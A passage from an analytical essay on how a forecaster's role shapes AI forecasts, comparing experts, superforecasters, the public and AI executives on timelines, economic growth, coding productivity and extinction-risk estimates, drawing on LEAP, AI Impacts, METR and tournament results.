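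The forecasts of LEAP's real experts were close to this example, with differences between individuals accounting for 51% of the variation and each person's own uncertainty for 49%. Role can explain only some of the 51%, and probably little of it, since experts in different professions gave such similar answers.

In their written reasons, experts drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could lead to highly autonomous systems.

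The public's answers fit MacKenzie's certainty trough poorly, because in the trough doubt rises again among outsiders. On driverless cars, the typical member of the public gave a range of 5% to 20%, narrower than the typical expert's range of 8% to 35%. This may only mean that the public had less practice at expressing uncertainty. The public's middle estimate was also lower, and the two ranges were about equally wide relative to each group's middle estimate.

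### Company leaders and the 23% figure

Most leaders of AI companies gave much earlier dates in public than the panel's forecasts implied. In January 2025, Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. The same month, Sam Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, which would be 2030 to 2035.

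LEAP's first surveys had no question that matched these claims. The closest one covered three scenarios for 2030, including a "rapid" scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The original report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario, but the experts had not been asked for that probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

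The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

so she would answer 36%, although her probability is 23%. If she had the same view of the panel and answered 23%, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

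The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that researchers will be able to score the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on how fast progress was. Ezra Karger, one of the LEAP researchers, also argued that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair for the comparison of professions, but the 23% was the report's closest match for what company leaders had said. The correction also can't show what respondents meant by their answers. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too.

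Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a good deal of progress. It included robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who doubted this had no slower scenario to choose, and the description may have raised their expectations.

### How the groups changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI directly. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A forecaster who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so 2050 is a slightly misleading summary of when experts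 expect it.

Even so, 2050 is more than two decades later than the dates Amodei and Altman gave. Part of this gap comes from LEAP's definition of AGI, which is strict enough that an executive could announce AGI years before any system met it. The system has to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

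The survey also repeated a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. These are the average levels that people who answered both times expected:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
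| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters' forecasts moved about twice as far as experts' and closed half of the gap between the two groups, while the public's hardly moved. On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts did. For example, they thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. In the ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a major AI accident or attack were also closer to each other than to the public's.

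These changes are evidence that a group's role doesn't fix its expectations. The superforecasters had the same role in both surveys, but by the second they had seen nine more months of AI development. The public lived through the same nine months, but many of them had probably followed AI less closely.

### Economists and AI specialists on growth

People who agree about how capable AI will become may still disagree about what it will do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates these disagreements by asking people for overall forecasts, then for forecasts that assume slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took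 eight hours on average.

The median forecasts of annual US economic growth were as follows:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

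Role made almost no difference to growth forecasts for the next few years. The largest gap was between economists and AI experts, whose forecasts for the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, were 3.5% and 5.3% a year. This is a serious disagreement, because an economy doubles in about 20 years at the lower rate and about 13 at the higher. But individual economists were uncertain over an even wider range, with median low and high figures of 1% and 7% in the same scenario.

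Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them. They also find that experts disagree about the economy mostly because they differ on what very capable AI would do, and less because they differ on how soon it will arrive. This fits the table, where economists and AI experts differ most when they assume the same capabilities.

The public gave rapid progress an average chance of 18.1%, higher than the economists' 14.0% or the superforecasters' 12.6%. The public's figure may be higher because they knew less about the scenarios, rather than because they expected more of AI. Someone who knows little about three scenarios may spread her probability fairly evenly across them, which raises the figure for whichever one better-informed people consider least likely.

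The survey may also understate some disagreement. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, and the researchers later excluded some of those. People from different professions who are willing to spend eight hours on economic forecasts may be more alike than those professions are as a whole.

Anthropic's survey of August 2026 implied a much larger gap in expected growth between US adults and the company's staff. Some of the difference between the two surveys comes from their methods. Anthropic's researchers derived growth from other answers, such as time saved, while Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly and showed people the historical figures. Even for the US public, Anthropic's method gave more than twice the 2.4% that Karger and colleagues found, although the samples and dates also differed. A person can sincerely expect AI to halve the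 time her work takes without having considered the effect on the whole economy.

### How wording moves a date by decades

The research group AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording more directly by giving people in the same role different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

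An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain it. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

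Forecasts also depended on how researchers were asked to answer. Half gave the number of years until a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

People who report the survey can therefore choose among very different dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey and found that the result for tasks had been reported far more widely than the result for occupations. He combined the two and used medians instead of averages, which moved the 50% date to 2073. He was not confident that medians were the better choice, but his result shows how much a headline date depends on decisions that readers rarely see.

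The effects of wording and role look like this side by side:

| Comparison | Difference in the date |
|---|---|
| AI researchers asked about all occupations or all tasks | 69 years |
| AI researchers giving probabilities or years | 17 years |
| AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia or elsewhere | 11 years |
| LEAP experts or the public, on eight-hour software tasks | 7 years |
| LEAP experts or superforecasters, on AGI | 3 years |

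Measured in years, wording has a larger effect than role, partly because the AI Impacts questions were about events much further away. Counting from spring 2026, the public's date for eight-hour tasks was about 11 years away and the experts' was about four, a larger ratio than the two-to-one effect of the answer format. Role can therefore matter a good deal for some questions, but a gap between two groups is poor evidence of a role effect unless both groups answered the same question in the same format.

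### Why executives stand out

Different definitions explain some of the gap between company leaders and LEAP's experts, but probably not two decades of it. Another possible explanation is the audience. An executive's forecast reaches investors, officials and potential hires, while a LEAP panellist's becomes part of a group median and can win her money if it is accurate. If audience accounts for the gap, executives would give later dates in a private survey than they do in public.

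Alternatively, executives may sincerely hold unusual views. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away is unlikely to found a company to build it, and would struggle to persuade investors if she did. We could not see this in LEAP's median even if all the leaders joined, because a handful of people barely affect the median of more than 300 answers. Murphy and colleagues also selected predictions they considered aggressive, so they were comparing bold remarks by a few people with the median of a large group.

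Anthropic's staff survey slightly supports this second explanation. Most employees don't speak for the company in public, yet they also expected a great deal from AI by 2030. However, they were giving their answers to their employer.

The best test would be to have executives answer LEAP's questions confidentially, using its definitions, and compare each person's answers with their public statements from the same month. Later dates in private would suggest that executives adjust their public forecasts for their audience, while similar dates would suggest that they believe what they say in public. Executives might refuse, or doubt that their answers would stay confidential. An easier test would be to tell a random half of the existing panel's experts that the institute would publish their forecasts with their names and employers. If this led only the industry staff to give earlier dates, that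 would be good evidence that their public role affects what they say.

Researchers could also recruit several hundred employees of the leading AI companies, record who owns shares and who speaks in public, and keep surveying those who leave. If employees still forecast early dates after leaving and selling their shares, neither their audience nor their financial stake could easily explain those forecasts.

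## Whose forecasts have come true

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

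| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

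The experts did worse than the superforecasters on questions such as those about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. In both fields, the experts expected more of the technology. Perhaps people tend to expect a lot of the field they have chosen, so how accurate they seem depends on how quickly it advances.

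Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the median of everyone's forecasts did not clearly beat that rule. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits such a rule.

Some forecasters learned from their mistakes faster than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which different groups repeatedly forecast benchmark scores. Superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated the scores the most. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. In LEAP, however, superforecasters raised their expectations faster than experts did between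 2025 and 2026.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and later scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. He writes that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, "and only a little".

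| | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (LEAP experts) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (LEAP experts) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
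| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The difference between roles hardly mattered on FrontierMath. Experts forecast a higher figure than LEAP's public panel did, but AI passed both more than three years before the forecast date.

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the panel forecast 14%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the panel had forecast about two solved problems and the model solved five. The four leading models had already solved three different problems between them. Scores also change as the test's makers replace the problems, which may be why Todd's figure is higher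 than the institute's.

The revenue total depends on how companies count sales, as the confusion over OpenAI's $70 billion showed. But the superforecasters' estimate was too low even with the smaller figure for OpenAI, roughly $50 billion. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion in September brings the total to about $115 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

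At least one group, the 421 people who forecast AI's 2025 progress in a survey by AI Digest, came close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people with some experience in AI, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high on one programming benchmark and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. The respondents had no special position or private information, so following AI closely may have helped more than any particular role.

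Todd has a stake in the result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, and in March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing executives' hype, so a finding that the executives were nearly right also vindicates him. He chose which forecasts to compare, too. But he published the forecasts he got wrong, and anyone can check the benchmark scores.

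His judgement of executives is the part most open to dispute. He writes that a listener who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That range allows a delay of only a year, but it also allows a prediction to take three times as long as stated. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. That would happen by 2028 if the forecast is up to a year late, but perhaps not until the mid-2030s if it takes up to three times as long. We can't tell from the short-range predictions which pattern is right.

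Todd also cites a claim that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely rapid. The figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so they are assessing their own work. However, the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure.

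### A problem expected in 2054

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, although formal validation could take several years.

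A proof of another Millennium problem followed in November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the search and says Claude supplied a key idea near the end. He published the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

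LEAP's experts also underestimated the pace of progress, though by less. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough, which he did in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

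A researcher with a median of 2054 might also have given a 5% chance of success within two years, and one such surprise would not show that her probabilities were bad. But AI solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026, so a single lucky proof can't explain the researchers' error. Being researchers did not prevent the error, and neither did anonymity, which removes most of the pressure to promote or play down AI.

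### Developers who felt faster

The best-known error in the other direction appeared in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

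Take a task that would last 100 minutes without AI. These are the times with AI that different people's estimates imply:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Even right after doing the work, the developers wrongly thought AI had saved them time. Salesmanship can't explain the outside experts' error either, because Becker and colleagues paid them up to $50 for an accurate answer. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI laboratories, yet as a group their forecast was within a percentage point of the economists' forecast.

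The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their large, demanding projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Fewer than half had used the main AI tool before.

METR, which ran the trial, started a larger one in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers the saving was 4%, with similar uncertainty. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

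Researchers then tried other methods, which also have problems. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff, and estimated that the tools made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The author treats this as an upper limit on the real gain. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about speed and value because people may use AI to do quick jobs that weren't worth doing before. The median worker claimed to be three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

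METR's own employees claimed the smallest gains of any group in that survey. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

The gains may be larger inside AI companies. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents must have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. If he is even roughly right, the experts who expected a large speed-up in early 2025 were wrong about the tools available then, but their forecast was only about a year early.

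### More code than software

AI tools have so far increased coding activity much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopters ended up recording 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use).

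The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not very easily. A simplified version of the standard formula, which gives both inputs equal weight, shows the consequence:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

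The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by 26%. At that stage, more AI barely helps until people work differently or AI also takes over some of the reviewing.

More apps have also appeared since mid-2025, particularly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where some of the largest gains could be.

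*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within twelve months, the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company met the goal in the tenth month. Output had barely moved when he announced it. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with practice. The changes became larger, and the share that engineers later had to undo did not increase.

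So this executive's target was realistic at a firm that gave its engineers unlimited AI tools. But he chose a measure close to the start of the process, where AI's effect is largest. Reviewers each had to handle twice as many changes, and increasingly approved them without comment.

### What executives predicted

Other executives made bolder claims with dates attached:

| Speaker | Prediction | Due | Result |
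|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents "join the workforce" | 2025 | Missed, though he had said "may" |
| Dario Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Open |

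Websites that grade such predictions have found few that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found no clear successes among five and blamed people who benefit from hype. But the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to fail than an executive's ordinary ones. In addition, one of its four misses came from a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, who expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.

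The score for Amodei's prediction about code can depend heavily on which code is counted. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of code changes were labeled as AI-authored by April 2026, 13 months after the prediction, which fits Todd's rule of six to 18 months. Yet in February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code, a leading AI coding tool, wrote only about 4% of the changes on GitHub. The share is higher in new projects, and *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that coding agents wrote nearly all the code in a large proportion of them. Amodei's prediction was several months early for enthusiastic companies and at least a year early for programming in general.

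The period covered by his warning about jobs won't end for years. At the 15 largest technology companies, the share of new hires with up to a year's experience fell from 15% in 2023 to 7% in late 2025. This is consistent with his warning, but LEAP panellists also attribute it to the wider economy, and a decline at 15 companies is far smaller than the loss he warned of, which was half of all entry-level office jobs.

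Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars have missed by much more than 18 months. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Tesla did not carry its first paying robotaxi passengers until June 2025, in a small fleet with an employee in each car. A chatbot can reach millions of people on the day its software is finished, whereas a robotaxi service also needs cars, permits and a very low rate of fatal mistakes.

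### Capability and diffusion

People may have underestimated what AI could do and overestimated how fast it would spread. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly said that models become impressive at the pace optimists predict but useful at the slower pace sceptics predict.

The capability half is well supported for recent years, at least for superforecasters, researchers and the public, but not for all earlier years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

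The diffusion half is partly wrong, because forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. The AI Digest respondents, who were more excited about AI than almost anyone, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by then, but the companies had $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only about $19 billion.

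People were too optimistic about what this use would achieve. Developers and experts overestimated how much time AI would save in early 2025, and executives expected it to change companies' output that year. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found a milder version of this optimism in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

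Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right. This prediction is fairly easy to get right for a few years, since national economies rarely change quickly.

The software studies show that a person who correctly predicted a large increase in AI-written code could still have been badly wrong about the number of useful programs. On their own, the studies don't prove that anyone made a bad forecast. Executives talk about code and tasks because those are what their models produce, and listeners then make their own assumptions about the results.

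Nobody can score officials and journalists in the same way, because they rarely attach dates and probabilities to what they expect.

### Correcting for a speaker's role

Anyone who ignored AI executives' forecasts and relied on the median researcher's would have been wrong by decades about AI's progress in mathematics. Ignoring the executives is nonetheless a common response. One reader of Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* compared them to executives of cryptocurrency and tobacco companies, and wrote that "it's their job to overhype". A listener can infer from a speaker's motive which way a forecast might be biased, but not by how much.

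A group's motives can also be a poor guide to its forecasts. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to match superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than experts (2030) or the public (2033) did, although superforecasters have the most to lose if AI replaces them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of them thought the benchmark was too easy for AI and that beating it would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in playing down the milestone, but it quotes their written reasons.

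A speaker's track record gives a better correction. A listener can collect the speaker's dated forecasts, including those that have not come true yet, and divide the time each event took by the time the speaker allowed. Suppose an executive's five forecasts have a typical ratio of 2, meaning that events took twice as long as forecast, and the executive now says that something will happen in two years. Doubling that would give four years, but all five forecasts could have been late through bad luck, so the listener should apply only part of the correction.

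How far a listener should correct a forecast based on the executive's record depends on how consistent such records usually are. If one past forecast carries as much weight as the listener's general belief that executives are unbiased, five independent forecasts should get a weight of 5/(5 + 1), or 83%. The correction factor then falls from 2 to 2^0.83, about 1.8, and a forecast of two years becomes 3.6 years.

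Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, though. If one new training method improves every model, it will raise the scores on many benchmarks at once, and a forecaster who failed to foresee it will be wrong about all of them. For n outcomes that each have a correlation of ρ with the others, the number of independent outcomes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the executive's five forecasts are worth only 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent forecasts. The weight falls to 54% and the corrected forecast to 2.9 years. Collecting more such forecasts hardly helps, because even 100 of them would be worth less than 1.25 independent ones.

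This also weakens the comparison between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI results makes the experts' view look about 65 times better supported, but this assumes the results were independent. If all four reflected a single surprise about language models, the ratio is only about 3, which is a reason to lean towards the experts on AI but not to dismiss the superforecasters.

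A correction that works for one kind of claim may also fail for another. Musk's delays with cars are a poor guide to how soon a chatbot will pass an exam, and an executive who is nearly right about her company's next model may be off by years about its use in hospitals. Speakers can change too, as the machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment did, and an old correction would then make their forecasts worse.

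When forecasts give dates, the ones that were too late come to light before the ones that were too early. The researchers who said 2054 already know that their date was too late, but if they were too early about something they expect in 2035, nobody will find out for years. This makes forecasters as a whole look more cautious than they are. Questions about a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, avoid the problem. The tournament's next set of questions comes due in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

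## How role affects estimates of risk

The 2022 tournament also asked about outcomes that nobody can score for decades, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Someone who puts that risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 0.1% both expect humanity to survive. If humanity does survive, the result will favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.05 (99.9% divided by 95%). If it doesn't, nobody will be alive to compare the forecasts. A person who misjudges next year's benchmark results soon finds out and can adjust, but an error about extinction risk can go uncorrected for a whole career, including any part of it that came from the person's role.

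Blame also affects risk estimates. Suppose an official expects ten times as much blame for allowing a disaster as for restricting a harmless model. To minimize expected blame, she should restrict any model with more than a 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, chance of causing a disaster. Observers may take the restriction as a sign that she thinks disaster is likely, and she has little reason to correct them, because 9% sounds like a weak basis for a ban. People may also start from the policy they prefer and work back to a risk estimate. A 10% chance of catastrophe would justify strict rules, so people have a motive to find a lower number if they dislike the rules and a higher one if they want them.

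The format of the question can also change estimates greatly. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10 million", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

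### Extinction estimates in the tournament

Rose Hadshar and the institute reported median risk estimates from superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Catastrophe meant AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in population to below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
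| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts gave the four AI results known by 2025 an average probability only about two and a half times as high as the superforecasters did. The two groups therefore differed more about risk than about capability, although ratios between very small probabilities tend to be large.

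Different timelines explain only a little of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high, so the groups mostly disagreed about what AGI would do to people once it existed. They disagreed less about what to do, and both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity.

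Participants spent four months discussing the questions and could earn money for persuading others, but neither side changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how much long-term risk others would see.

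The participants gave more ordinary reasons. Several complained that the written discussions were slow, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the apparent effect of expertise may come from belonging to a movement that worries about AI. Temperament may matter as well. People who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which working on AI can't easily explain.

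The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. The test was fairly weak, since many of the scored questions were about subjects such as hydrogen prices. Still, the superforecasters' low forecasts of AI progress don't show that their estimates of extinction risk were too low.

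The organisers' other measure rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, the median estimate for the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But there were only five such experts, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting the distant future.

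### What AI researchers say

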